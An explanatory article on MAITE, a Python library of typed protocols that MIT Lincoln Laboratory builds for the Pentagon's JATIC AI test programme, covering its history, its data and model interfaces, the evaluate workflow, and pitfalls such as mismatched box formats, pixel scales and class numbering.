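# MAITE: the common Python interfaces for the Pentagon's AI testing tools

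## Why MAITE was made and who develops it

MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) is an open-source Python library for the test and evaluation (T&E) of machine-learning models. T&E means measuring how well a system performs, and under what conditions it fails, before and during its use. MAITE's core defines what a model, a dataset or a metric must look like in code, so that testing tools by different authors can work together. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US government, develops MAITE for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a US Defense Department programme. MAITE covers supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers.

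### The interoperability problem

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs still works in fog. The model comes from a university group that uses PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks, and the photographs come from a team that uses TensorFlow, another such framework. A third library supplies the augmentation (a deliberate change to the input) that adds fog to the images, and a fourth supplies the metric that scores the boxes the model draws around vehicles.

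All four work well on their own. But X requires images in batches, with colour values between 0 and 1, while Y delivers them one at a time, with values from 0 to 255. X describes a box by two opposite corners, and A requires one corner, a width and a height. The tester has to write conversion code for every such mismatch. If she forgets to convert the colour values or the boxes, the program may well finish and print a wrong score.

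MAITE's developers say that a model can usually work with a given dataset, augmentation and set of metrics, but only after someone writes a fair amount of translation code for that one job. Such code can take a long time to write, break easily or lack proper documentation.

The amount of translation code also grows faster than the number of tools. An evaluation involves four handovers, because images go from the dataset to the augmentation and then to the model, and the metric needs both the model's predictions and the dataset's true labels. With n datasets, n augmentations, n models and n metrics, each with its own format, every handover has n × n possible pairings, so a tester who wants to combine the tools freely needs 4n² pieces of translation code. If everybody agrees on one format, each tool needs at most one wrapper, for a total of at most 4n. A wrapper is a small piece of code that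 gives an existing object the interface another tool requires.

With one tool of each kind, the two totals are equal. With ten of each, the total is 400 translations without the common format and 40 wrappers with it. Adding an eleventh model then requires twenty new translations without the common format (ten for the augmentations and ten for the metrics), or one wrapper with it.

These figures are upper limits, since many libraries already share conventions and nobody tests every combination. They still show that the benefit depends on how many people adopt the format. MAITE's developers hope for a feedback cycle in which compatible tools attract users, and demand from those users leads to more compatible tools.

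### JATIC and the office that runs it

JATIC belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Defense Department's work on AI. On 21 November 2022, the CDAO's Test and Evaluation Directorate issued a call to industry for JATIC prototypes, with registration open until 3 January 2023 (Bennet, 2022). The call, published in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, describes JATIC as "a suite of interoperable software tools for comprehensive AI model T&E". The office wanted the prototypes in fiscal year 2023 and limited them to two computer vision problems: image classification, in which a model names what a picture shows, and object detection, in which it also marks where each object is.

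Interoperability was thus part of the plan before any of the tools existed. This was necessary because several vendors working in parallel will build incompatible testing tools unless somebody gives them a common interface. MAITE's first release came less than six months after the call.

The CDAO's Assessment and Assurance Division manages JATIC, according to the documentation of Checkmaite, an application that began as a single place for all of JATIC's tools. The documentation gives the funding period as fiscal years 2023 to 2029 (October 2022 to September 2029). Congress approves the defence budget each year, so funding for the later years is only planned. JATIC's stated mission is to speed up the testing of AI models for testers across the department and for its partners in research laboratories, industry and universities. The results should give the department insight into the performance,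 effectiveness, robustness and safety of its AI systems. The division's wider task is to give people from commanders to taxpayers what CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) calls "justified confidence" that these systems meet their requirements.

The CDAO's place in the department has changed since the call. Its head used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the department put the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The memo ordering the move described it as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

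On 13 November 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported the change the same day. The new name reflects President Trump's September order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", not a technical advance. MAITE's notices still use the name CDAO.

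The department promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted, and the evidence on JATIC, though mostly indirect, is consistent with that. A copy of CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page from July 2026 still lists the programme among the office's resources, and a new version of MAITE appeared six days after the renaming. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office had cut its public leadership page to two people and that Pentagon spokespersons gave her no updated account of its structure. The division that managed JATIC may since have been renamed or moved.

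### Protocols and static type checking

A library that wants to impose a common format can provide a base class, a template from which every compatible model must inherit. MAITE's developers chose Python protocols instead. A protocol is a Python class that lists the attributes and methods an object must have, with their types. It has nothing to do with network protocols. Five lines are enough to show one at work, once the program has imported `Protocol` from Python's `typing` module:

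```python
class Classifier(Protocol):
    def classify(self, image: bytes) -> str: ...
class CatFinder:
    def classify(self, image: bytes) -> str: return "cat"
model: Classifier = CatFinder()
```

The first two lines define the protocol `Classifier`, which covers anything with a `classify` method that takes an image, here as raw bytes, and returns text. The three dots take the place of an ordinary method's instructions. Lines three and four define `CatFinder`, which has such a method. The last line creates a `CatFinder` and labels it a `Classifier`.

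The label is correct even though `CatFinder` does not inherit from `Classifier` and its author may never have heard of `Classifier`. This is because of structural typing, which judges whether an object fits a type by its attributes and methods rather than by the class it inherits from. The more common rule in Python is nominal typing, which goes by inheritance. Python's *Protocols and structural subtyping* gives the example of a Dog, which counts as an Animal under the nominal rule only if the class Dog inherits from the class Animal. Under the structural rule, Dog only needs to have everything Animal has, with compatible types. Python programmers had long worked this way without formal checks and called it "duck typing". In *PEP 544*, Levkivskyi, Lehtosalo and Langa (2017) proposed protocols as a static version of duck typing for Python 3.8.

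A static type checker looks for type mismatches in code without running it. MAITE's developers recommend Microsoft's Pyright, which reports no errors in the five lines. If someone renames the method in `CatFinder` to `label`, or makes it return a number, Pyright reports an error at the last line. Python would still run that line, because it does not enforce type labels. The program would fail later, when a testing tool called the missing method, perhaps after an hour of loading data.

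`CatFinder` passes the type check even though it answers "cat" to every image, because a type checker compares names and types, not what the values mean. In the fog test, a box given as two corners and a box given as one corner, a width and a height are both four numbers, so a type checker can't distinguish them. MAITE's developers acknowledge this limit and write the conditions on meaning into each protocol's documentation, which programmers have to read and obey. A common interface like this therefore removes some mismatches automatically and gives programmers one agreed text to follow for the rest.

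### Design objectives

MAITE has five protocols (Dataset, DataLoader, Augmentation, Model and Metric), and its developers designed them around five objectives:

- Modularity: two components that meet the same expectations should be able to replace each other in a test.
- Extensibility: anyone should be able to write a new component, with few imports from outside.
- Simplicity: the expectations should be as simple as possible, yet detailed enough to give useful guarantees to whoever combines the components.
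- Safety: it should be clear which components are compatible, and compatible ones should work together as expected. The word does not refer here to the dangers of AI.
- Reproducibility: testers should find it easy to repeat an evaluation, whether to update it or to audit the result.

MAITE is extensible mainly because it uses structural typing. A component can satisfy a protocol without inheriting from any MAITE class, so two tools can share an interface without depending on each other. According to MAITE's documentation, the library's core needs only two other packages, NumPy for arrays of numbers and a small package of typing tools.

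Simplicity and safety conflict, because each requirement added to a protocol lets the type checker catch more mistakes but makes more work for everyone who implements it. Reproducibility is the least developed objective. MAITE's developers acknowledge that they have no standard for building a whole test pipeline and no central way to record one, and they describe reproducibility as something they would like the protocols to make possible.

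They also define interoperability as the degree to which a library exposes MAITE components and MAITE tasks (functions that take components and return components or results). This definition is practical because one can apply it by inspecting a library's public functions. However, it measures conformity to the standard, so a library could rate highly before anybody had combined its components with someone else's.

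### Who develops and pays for it

MAITE comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, although the copyright notice on its package page names the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the owner and does not mention the laboratory. According to the notice, the work falls under Air Force Contract FA8702-15-D-0001, which the laboratory's guide for sponsors identifies as the prime contract covering all its federally sponsored work. The code is also in a GitHub account called mit-ll-ai-technology, in which "ll" plausibly stands for the laboratory. The notice still gives the old contract number, although MIT has since won a new contract to run the laboratory. The new contract is worth $12.21 billion and is due to last until 31 March 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation*.

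The notice lists two sponsors, the CDAO and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary's office is also the primary sponsor of the laboratory's prime contract, and the CDAO has reported to that office since August 2025. According to the notice, the views in the material are those of its authors and not official policy.

Quansight, a company that specialises in open-source Python software, helped Lincoln Laboratory with version 0.3.0 of MAITE. MAITE's *Changelog* lists Quansight's contribution as the "Phase-1 protocol" and the basis of a system for registering providers and hubs, from which a program can fetch ready-made models and datasets.

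MAITE is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. It comes without a warranty. The package is also marked Distribution Statement A, which means the Defense Department has approved it for public release without limits on distribution. A company or university can therefore install MAITE and build on it without a defence contract.

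### Releases

Version 0.1.0 came out on 12 May 2023, when the library was still called jatic-toolbox. The developers renamed it MAITE with version 0.3.0, on 20 December 2023. The next day they released four more versions, mostly to make small fixes to the package's documentation and description. With the last of these, 0.3.4, they published MAITE on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python users install software. Later releases include 0.9.1, which piwheels' *maite* page dates to 18 December 2025, and 0.10.5, whose signature PyPI verified on 19 November 2026. Version numbers aren't decimals, so 0.10 comes after 0.9.

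After three and a half years, MAITE's version number still starts with zero. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used convention for numbering software, uses a leading zero for initial development, when anything may change at any time and users should not treat the interface as stable. MAITE's developers warned at the first release that they had not reached a stable version 1.0.0, and in March 2024 version 0.5.0 broke code written for earlier versions.

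This matters more for MAITE than for most libraries because its purpose is to give other tools stable interfaces, and a change to one protocol can require changes to every compatible tool. Projects usually protect themselves by relying only on versions known to work. MAITE's developers did this in version 0.2.0, which they restricted to releases of torchmetrics, a library of metrics, from before version 1.0, which had changed that library's interface. A team that builds on MAITE can likewise tie its project to MAITE 0.10.5 and rerun the type checker before moving to a newer release.

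## How MAITE describes data and models

### Components, tasks and primitives

MAITE divides the parts of an evaluation into components, tasks and primitives. A component is an object that fits one of five protocols and follows the written conditions on meaning. A Dataset gives access to individual data items, and a DataLoader delivers them in batches. An Augmentation changes a batch, a Model turns inputs into predictions, and a Metric measures how well the predictions agree with the true answers.

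A MAITE primitive is a kind of value that the protocols use as an attribute, argument or return value, such as an image or a set of boxes. A MAITE task is a function that accepts only components and primitives. It can return components, primitives or common Python objects such as a pandas table, but according to MAITE's documentation, other tasks cannot take those Python objects as input.

A MAITE task also has to accept every object that fits the protocol. A function that works only with one vendor's Dataset class is therefore not a MAITE task, even if that class is a correct Dataset. Type checkers can't enforce this because MAITE has no protocol for tasks, which vary too much in their number of arguments.

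### Items and batches

MAITE represents one item of data as a tuple, a group of values in a fixed order, containing an input, a target and metadata. For the vehicle detector in the fog test, the input is a photograph, the target is the set of true boxes, and the metadata might record the visibility in metres. A batch is a tuple of three sequences, one each for the inputs, targets and metadata. The sequences share the same order, so the third target belongs to the third photograph.

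Each item's metadata needs only an `id`, either a string or an integer. Dataset creators can add other fields, such as the hour when a camera took the picture. Models never receive this information, but testers use it to break down the results, for example to compare a model's accuracy by day and by night.

The form of the input and the target depends on the problem type. In image classification, the input is an array of shape (C, H, W), where C is the number of colour channels, H the height and W the width. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has the shape (3, 32, 32). This order is PyTorch's convention, so images with the colour channels last, as is usual in TensorFlow, need their axes reordered.

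The target in image classification is an array with one value per class. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) gives an example with four classes, numbered from 0. If the true class is number 2, the dataset's target is [0, 0, 1, 0]. A model's prediction for the same image might be [0.1, 0.0, 0.7, 0.2], which is correct because the highest value is in the same position as the 1.

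In object detection, a target needs three attributes: `boxes`, `labels` and `scores`. Suppose class 0 is "car", class 1 is "truck" and class 2 is "bus", and a model finds a car and a bus:

```python
boxes  = [[10, 20, 50, 40], [60, 15, 90, 35]]
labels = [0, 2]
scores = [0.9, 0.6]
```

Each box gives the x and y coordinates of one corner, then those of the opposite corner, measured from the top left of the image. The car's box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, so its area is 800 pixels. A tool that wrongly treated the last two numbers as a width and a height would get an area of 2,000. The scores are the model's confidence in each box. Since version 0.8.0, a model can instead return one score per class for each box, such as [0.9, 0.1, 0.0] for the car.

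MAITE uses the same target format for a dataset's ground truth and a model's predictions, so a metric can compare them directly. This is slightly awkward in object detection, where a dataset has to supply scores for its ground-truth boxes. One of MAITE's examples sets these scores to one, and another sets them to zero.

### Dataset, DataLoader and Model

Without their documentation, the three protocols come down to a few lines. `InputType` and `TargetType` stand for the forms that belong to the problem type:

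```python
class Dataset(Protocol):
    metadata: DatasetMetadata
    def __getitem__(self, ind: int) -> tuple[InputType, TargetType, DatumMetadata]: ...
    def __len__(self) -> int: ...

class DataLoader(Protocol):
    def __iter__(self) -> Iterator[tuple[Sequence[InputType],
        Sequence[TargetType], Sequence[DatumMetadata]]]: ...

class Model(Protocol):
    metadata: ModelMetadata
    def __call__(self, input_batch: Sequence[InputType]) -> Sequence[TargetType]: ...
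```

Python itself defines the method names with double underscores. The `__getitem__` method lets a programmer write `dataset[5]` to get the item at index 5, and `__len__` makes `len(dataset)` work. The `__iter__` method lets a loop go through batches one at a time, and `__call__` lets a program use a model like a function, as in `model(batch)`. Many existing datasets already have the first two methods, so a wrapper often only has to rearrange what they return.

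Programs can retrieve items from a Dataset in any order, while a DataLoader only has to deliver batches in sequence. The metadata of a Dataset or a Model must contain a string `id` and may contain `index2label`, a dictionary that maps class numbers to names.

A newer protocol, FieldwiseDataset, extends Dataset with the methods `get_input`, `get_target` and `get_metadata`, which let a tool fetch only the part of each item it needs. For example, a tool that counts the images in each class needs only the targets, but with a plain Dataset it has to fetch whole items and may load every image from disk. Every FieldwiseDataset is also a Dataset, so older tools can still use it.

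### A minimal model

The following model sorts photographs into "night" (class 0) and "day" (class 1) by their average brightness:

```python
from collections.abc import Sequence
import numpy as np
import maite.protocols.image_classification as ic
from maite.protocols import ArrayLike, ModelMetadata

class DayNight:
    metadata: ModelMetadata = {"id": "day-night"}

    def __call__(self, batch: Sequence[ArrayLike]) -> Sequence[np.ndarray]:
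        means = [float(np.asarray(image).mean()) for image in batch]
        return [np.array([1 - m, m]) for m in means]

model: ic.Model = DayNight()
```

If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a picture with an average of 0.7 gets the prediction [0.3, 0.7], which means "day". As with `CatFinder`, the type checker checks the model against the protocol at the last line. MAITE's helper function `pyright_analyze` runs Pyright on an object or file from within Python.

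Small changes to `DayNight` show what the type checker can detect:

| Change to the model | Result of the type check |
|---|---|
| Remove `metadata`, or leave out its `id` | Error |
| Rename `__call__` to `predict` | Error |
| Return one NumPy array for the whole batch | Error, because a NumPy array does not count as a `Sequence` |
| Accept only `Sequence[np.ndarray]` | Error, because the argument type is too narrow |
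| Return a list of numbers for each image | No error |
| Return the word "day" or "night" for each image | No error, because `ArrayLike` includes text |
| Swap the two values in each prediction | No error |

`DayNight` returns NumPy arrays, although the protocol requires only `ArrayLike`. This is safe because every NumPy array is an `ArrayLike`, so a tool that accepts any `ArrayLike` can handle the model's output.

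A model may return a narrower type than the protocol specifies, but it must accept every argument type the protocol allows. A testing tool's developer knows only that the model is an `ic.Model`, so the tool may pass it PyTorch tensors (PyTorch's name for arrays) or nested lists. A model that accepts only NumPy arrays could then crash. Programmers call these rules covariance for return values and contravariance for arguments.

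The rule puts the work of conversion on whoever writes the component. In `DayNight`, the call to `np.asarray` does that work.

### How ArrayLike connects NumPy and PyTorch

`ArrayLike` covers anything that NumPy can turn into an array. A component written with NumPy calls `np.asarray(x)` on whatever it receives, and one written with PyTorch calls `torch.as_tensor(x)`. Each can then use its own library internally, and its author doesn't need to know which library the other component uses.

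Neither call copies any data if the array already belongs to the right library. NumPy arrays and PyTorch tensors in the computer's main memory can also share the same stored numbers, so converting between them usually takes almost no time or extra memory. For a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in 32-bit numbers, this avoids copying 12 megabytes. Converting a Python list requires a copy, as does changing the number format, for example from whole numbers to decimals.

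If a converted array shares memory with the original, a component that changes the converted array also changes the original. The augmentation examples in MAITE's documentation therefore copy an image before modifying it.

NumPy can't read a tensor stored in a graphics processor's memory, so `np.asarray` stops with an error unless someone first moves the tensor to main memory. The type checker gives no warning, because a tensor has the same type wherever it is stored.

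`ArrayLike` is also very broad. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *generic*, a reference page for the part of MAITE that all problem types share, it is another name for NumPy's `numpy.typing.ArrayLike`. The full definition appears in the signature of NRTK's *MAITEImageClassificationAugmentation*, a wrapper from a toolkit that alters images to test how robust models are. The type includes single numbers, text, raw bytes and nested sequences of these, so a type checker would accept the string "day" as either an image or a prediction.

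### What the type checker misses

Array shapes exist only once a program runs, so a static type checker can't verify them. For example, the sample code for *object_detection.Dataset* in MAITE's own documentation stores the labels for an image with two objects in an array of shape (2, 1), a column of two numbers, although the protocol requires shape (2,), a plain list of two. MAITE's developers have run a type checker on such examples automatically since version 0.7.0, but it accepts both shapes because both are `ArrayLike`. If a metric compares this column with a model's two predicted labels, NumPy produces a 2 × 2 table of comparisons instead of two answers and reports no error.

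The same problem can arise with the meaning of the values. Suppose a dark photograph has an average brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is about 0.08, and `DayNight` correctly predicts "night" with [0.92, 0.08]. If the dataset provides values from 0 to 255, the same model returns [−19, 20] and predicts "day", as it will for almost any picture that isn't completely black.

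Reading the documentation carefully would not prevent this error, because MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE Layered Architecture* allows pixel values in "[0, 255] or [0, 1]". MAITE therefore leaves one of the two mismatches in the fog test unresolved. Its documentation settles the other by requiring each box to be given as two corners, but the tester still has to make sure that her data follow this rule.

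Class order is harder to verify because the class numbers look right even when they refer to different classes. If a model's classes are car, truck and bus, in that order, and a dataset's are bus, car and truck, a perfect model scores zero. A program could detect this by comparing the two `index2label` dictionaries, but neither the model nor the dataset has to have one.

The developers of Checkmaite, the application that brings JATIC's tools together, responded with stricter rules. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite (API) Conventions* requires every model and dataset to have `index2label` and the corners of boxes to be whole numbers. The type checker flags code that relies on `index2label` because MAITE doesn't guarantee it, so programmers following the conventions must switch off the warning on those lines. A model can therefore satisfy MAITE's protocol and still lack something Checkmaite requires.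 OpenTeams says MAITE may adopt some of these rules later.

The written conditions are programmers' only authority on the points that the type checker can't cover, but they also contain small mistakes. The page on the image classification Dataset says that both images and targets should have the shape (C, H, W), which contradicts the rule that targets have one value per class. For video, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Dataset* page describes `index2label` as a dictionary from numbers to names but gives its type as a dictionary from names to numbers.

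Checks that run with the program could find some of these errors, and MAITE's developers are exploring them as an option. Other protocol libraries already support such checks. RadarML's *Verification using Type Checking* recommends them as a last line of defence, using tools such as beartype that inspect the values a function receives and returns. Such a check could reject the column of labels, or a box with three coordinates instead of four, but it would not detect a bus labelled as a truck.

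### How the design changed

In the first release, models took their inputs in dictionaries. The developers switched to arrays in version 0.2.0 because most deep-learning frameworks use them. At that point, image classification and object detection had separate protocols, `ImageClassifier` and `ObjectDetector`.

The developers reorganised MAITE's whole design in version 0.5.0. According to the changelog, they did so because of the experience of a growing number of users and to support more kinds of use. Since then, every Model has had the same method names whatever the problem type, and only the types of its inputs and targets differ, so one evaluation function can work for several problem types. The redesign also required all components except Dataset to work only with batches. The developers temporarily removed the code that loaded ready-made components from other libraries. In version 0.8.0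 they added wrappers for torchmetrics and for YOLO, a family of object detectors.

Version 0.6.0 of MAITE removed the requirement to install PyTorch, so teams can work entirely in another framework. The developers also changed batches into sequences of single items, so a batch can hold images of different sizes, which can't form one regular array. A model that needs a single array has to combine the images itself, as the linear classifier in MAITE's documentation does.

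Version 0.7.0 added the `metadata` attribute to every protocol except DataLoader. A model without that attribute fit the protocol in version 0.6.1 but not in 0.7.0. An `id` lets a tool record which model and dataset produced a result, which helps make results reproducible. In version 0.7.2, the developers based `ArrayLike` on NumPy's type.

Version 0.8.0 loosened a written requirement, so models no longer had to return values that are all positive and add up to 1. This makes existing models easier to wrap, but metrics can no longer rely on those properties. FieldwiseDataset came after version 0.8.1.

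### Which problem types MAITE covers

MAITE now has protocols for three problem types: image classification, object detection and multi-object tracking, in which a model follows several objects through a video. Tracking is the newest, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's reference for version 0.9.2, *protocols (by AI problem)*, lists only the other two.

In tracking, the input is a stream of video frames. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *VideoFrame*, each frame has its pixels in the shape (C, H, W), its time in seconds, a time stamp from the video file, and an index. The index counts only the frames the stream delivers, so if a tester keeps every tenth frame to save time, frame 20 of the original video has index 2. Matching results to the original video by index would then lead to the wrong frames, and matching by time avoids this.

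MAITE has no protocols for text or for generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, but others can add problem types without changing its code. They choose types for the input, the target and the metadata, put these into the general versions of the five protocols, and write down the conditions on what the values mean. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE User Types* gives speech recognition as an example, where the input is an array of sound samples and the target is text, though MAITE itself does not include a speech protocol.

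Someone who doesn't insert the types loses most of the protection, because the type checker treats the missing types as `Any`, Python's label for values of unknown type, and accepts any value. A dataset of sound recordings could then pass as input for a model that expects photographs.

The same procedure would work for a text model whose answers can be checked against known correct ones, such as a translation system that testers compare with human translations. Open-ended chatbots fit less well. A MAITE dataset attaches a target to each input, but many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Each reply in a conversation also depends on the model's earlier replies, while a MAITE model receives a batch of inputs and returns one prediction for each. A developer could put a whole conversation into one input and a scoring guide into the target, but the target would then no longer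 be an answer to compare with the prediction, and the metric would have to apply the guide to score the prediction.

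## How an evaluation runs

### One call to `evaluate`

MAITE's central task is `evaluate`, which runs a model on a dataset and scores the predictions. In the fog test, the tester could call it like this:

```python
results, predictions, batches = evaluate(
    model=detector,
    dataset=photographs,
    metric=precision,
    augmentation=fog,
    batch_size=8,
    return_preds=True,
    return_augmented_data=True,
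)
```

With 80 photographs, `evaluate` forms ten batches of eight. Each batch goes through the augmentation, which adds the fog, and the model then makes predictions for the foggy images. The metric receives these predictions together with the true targets and the metadata, and computes the result after the last batch. In simplified form, the procedure is a short loop, in which `make_batches` stands for the code that groups the items:

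```python
for batch in make_batches(dataset, batch_size):
    images, targets, metadata = augmentation(batch)
    predictions = model(images)
    metric.update(predictions, targets, metadata)
results = metric.compute()
```

The model receives only the images, so it has no access to the true answers.

The tester has to provide either a dataset or a dataloader, and `evaluate` raises an error if both are missing. The augmentation and the metric are optional. The `batch_size` setting, which defaults to one item, applies only to a dataset, because a dataloader already delivers batches. Larger batches usually run faster on a graphics processor but need more memory. The tester can also replace `collate_fn`, the function that combines items into a batch. The default function keeps the items in their original order.

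The type checker can also detect incompatible components in a call, a feature that MAITE's changelog lists under version 0.8.0. For example, if a tester combines an image classifier with a metric for object detection, the type checker reports an error because the classifier returns arrays and the metric needs boxes, labels and scores.

`evaluate` returns, in order, a dictionary of the metric's results, the model's predictions, and the batches as the model received them, including the fog. The predictions are empty unless the tester sets `return_preds`, and the batches are empty unless she sets `return_augmented_data`. (A note in MIT's *evaluate*, the function's reference page, swaps the two settings.) Both are off by default, which saves memory. A thousand 12-megabyte colour images, for example, take up 12 gigabytes. With both settings on, the tester can investigate a low score by drawing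 the predicted boxes on the images the model received.

### Predicting and scoring separately

Two other tasks each do half of this work. The first, `predict`, runs the model, with or without an augmentation, and returns the predictions without scoring them. A tester can use it to look at a model's output before choosing a metric. The photographs don't need true labels, but a MAITE dataset has to return a target with every image, so a wrapper for unlabelled photographs must fill in a placeholder.

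`evaluate_from_predictions` does the scoring by comparing what MIT's *Reference* calls "pre-calculated predictions" with the true targets, so it doesn't need the model. This saves time when the model is slow. If a detector needs one second per photograph, 10,000 photographs take almost three hours. `evaluate` accepts only one metric per call, so using it to try a second metric would take another three hours, while scoring stored predictions may take only minutes. A company could also share its model's predictions without sharing the model, although the tester would have to trust that the predictions are genuine.

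Stored predictions must stay in the same order as the true targets. A MAITE target has no field that identifies its photograph, so no one could detect a mix-up from the predictions alone.

### Augmentations

An Augmentation takes a batch, including the targets and metadata, and returns a batch of the same form. It needs the targets because some changes to an image also change the right answer. If an augmentation mirrors a photograph 100 pixels wide, a car in the box [10, 20, 50, 40] moves to [50, 20, 90, 40]. If the augmentation mirrored the image but left the box unchanged, a detector that located the car correctly would be scored as wrong.

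Fog leaves the boxes where they are. The following augmentation, shown without its imports, blends each image with white and records how much fog it added:

```python
class FogMetadata(DatumMetadata):
    fog: float

class Fog:
    metadata: AugmentationMetadata = {"id": "fog"}

    def __call__(self, batch: tuple[Sequence[ArrayLike],
            Sequence[od.TargetType], Sequence[DatumMetadata]]):
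        images, targets, metadata = batch
        fog = [random() for _ in images]
        foggy = [(1 - f) * np.asarray(x) + f for x, f in zip(images, fog)]
        notes = [FogMetadata(**m, fog=f) for m, f in zip(metadata, fog)]
        return foggy, targets, notes
```

`random()` picks a number between 0 and 1 for each image. If it picks 0.5, a dark pixel with the value 0.2 becomes 0.6. The new metadata include every existing field plus one called `fog`. MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests recording the angle of a random rotation in the same way. The metric receives the metadata too, so it could report separate scores for light and heavy fog.

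Like `DayNight`, `Fog` works only if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If they range from 0 to 255, `Fog` just darkens the images.

### Metrics

A Metric has three methods. `update` stores a batch of predictions and true targets, `compute` calculates the score from everything stored so far, and `reset` clears the stored data.

A metric accumulates data because averaging the scores of separate batches can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model gets all eight images in one batch right and both images in the final batch wrong. The average of the two batch scores is 0.5, but the model's accuracy across all ten images is 0.8. Some metrics need only running totals, but others have to keep every prediction until the end, which takes more memory.

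The accuracy metric in MAITE's documentation keeps two totals, the number of images and the number of correct predictions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests it on four images in two batches:

| Batch | Prediction | Predicted class | True class | Correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.8, 0.1, 0.0, 0.1] | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | [0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1] | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | [0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1] | 2 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
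| 2 | [0.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.9] | 3 | 3 | 3 of 4 |

After the first batch, `compute` returns 0.5. After the second it returns 0.75, because calling `compute` doesn't clear the totals. If the tester had called `reset` between the batches, the second result would have been 1.0.

MIT's *Hugging Face Image Classification Example* (2024) applies the same procedure to a real model, an image classifier. The model labels 256 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and gets 244 right, an accuracy of 0.9531.

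A tester who uses one metric object for several evaluations should call `reset` between them, because MIT's description of `evaluate` includes no guarantee that the function clears the metric first. Without a reset, results from an earlier run could end up in a later score.

### When a valid metric gives a misleading score

The documentation's example for object detection measures how well predicted boxes overlap with true ones. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The value is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The example has one image with three predicted and three true boxes:

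| Predicted box | True box | Shared area | Total area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 12, 12] | [1, 1, 10, 10] | 81 | 121 | 0.669 |
| [100, 100, 120, 120] | [100, 100, 120, 120] | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| [180, 180, 270, 270] | [200, 200, 300, 300] | 4,900 | 13,200 | 0.371 |

In the last row, the predicted box is 90 pixels wide and high, so its area is 8,100, and the true box has an area of 10,000. They overlap in a square from 200 to 270 in both directions, which has an area of 70 × 70 = 4,900. Together the boxes cover 8,100 + 10,000 − 4,900 = 13,200, so the IoU is 4,900 / 13,200 ≈ 0.371. The metric returns the average of the three IoU values, 0.680.

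This metric fits MAITE's protocol and passes the type check, but it is unsuitable for a real test. It ignores the labels and scores, so a detector that labels every car a bus gets the same result as one that labels them correctly. It also pairs boxes by their position in the list. If the model returns the same three boxes in reverse order, the IoU values become 0, 1 and 0, and the result falls from 0.680 to 0.333. Detectors often list boxes by confidence, and a dataset's creator has no reason to use the same order.

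Lists of different lengths also cause problems. With three predicted and two true boxes, NumPy stops with an error. But if one list has a single box, NumPy compares it with every box in the other list and reports no error. A model that finds only the first of the three objects therefore gets (0.669 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.223. If a model finds nothing in an image with one object, there are no values to average, so NumPy returns "not a number" for that image, and the metric returns the same for the whole dataset.

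MIT Lincoln Laboratory presents the code as a simplified example, so these weaknesses don't count against MAITE's real tools.

Standard detection metrics instead match boxes by overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU). They usually process the predicted boxes from most to least confident. Each prediction is matched to the true box of the same class with the largest IoU, if that IoU reaches a threshold and no earlier prediction has been matched to it. A predicted box without a match is a false positive, and a true box without a match is a miss. The Python library mednet also compares all true boxes with the detected ones and marks detections without a match. Another library, detectools, sets the threshold at 0.5 by default.

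With that threshold, and assuming correct labels, the example has two matches, one false positive and one miss. Reversing the list doesn't change these counts. Two of the three predictions are correct, so precision is 2/3, and the model found two of the three objects, so recall is also 2/3. The most common summary, mean average precision (mAP), measures how precise the predictions remain as a tester accepts less confident boxes to find more objects, and averages the result over the classes.

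mAP can hide differences that the simpler metric reveals. An example in MIT's *metrics.torchmetrics.TMDetectionMetric* has one predicted box whose IoU with the true box is about 0.776. At a threshold of 0.5 this counts as a match, so the score is a perfect 1.0. A tester who needs exact positions should choose a higher threshold.

### A complete detection test

MIT's *Torchvision Object Detection Example* (2024) combines all the components. The model is Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and the data are four photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes. Both come from Torchvision, PyTorch's image library. The metric is mAP at a threshold of 0.5, from TorchMetrics, and the augmentation is random noise from the Kornia library. COCO records each bounding box as one corner, a width and a height, so the dataset wrapper converts it to two corners.

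The model scores 0.3713 on the clean photographs and 0.2338 on the noisy ones, a fall of more than a third. Four photographs are far too few to judge how robust Faster R-CNN is to noise. The tutorial also sets the detector to discard every box with a confidence below 0.9, which can lower both scores. To test robustness as well as accuracy, the tester only needs to add one argument, `augmentation=noise`.

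### Models and datasets with different class numbers

Even two popular detectors can number the same classes differently. MIT's *Wrap an Object Detection Model* (2025) runs Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 on the same photograph of a bus and four people. Both models find all five objects, and both fit the protocol once wrapped, but Faster R-CNN returns 1 for a person and 6 for a bus, while YOLOv8 returns 0 and 5.

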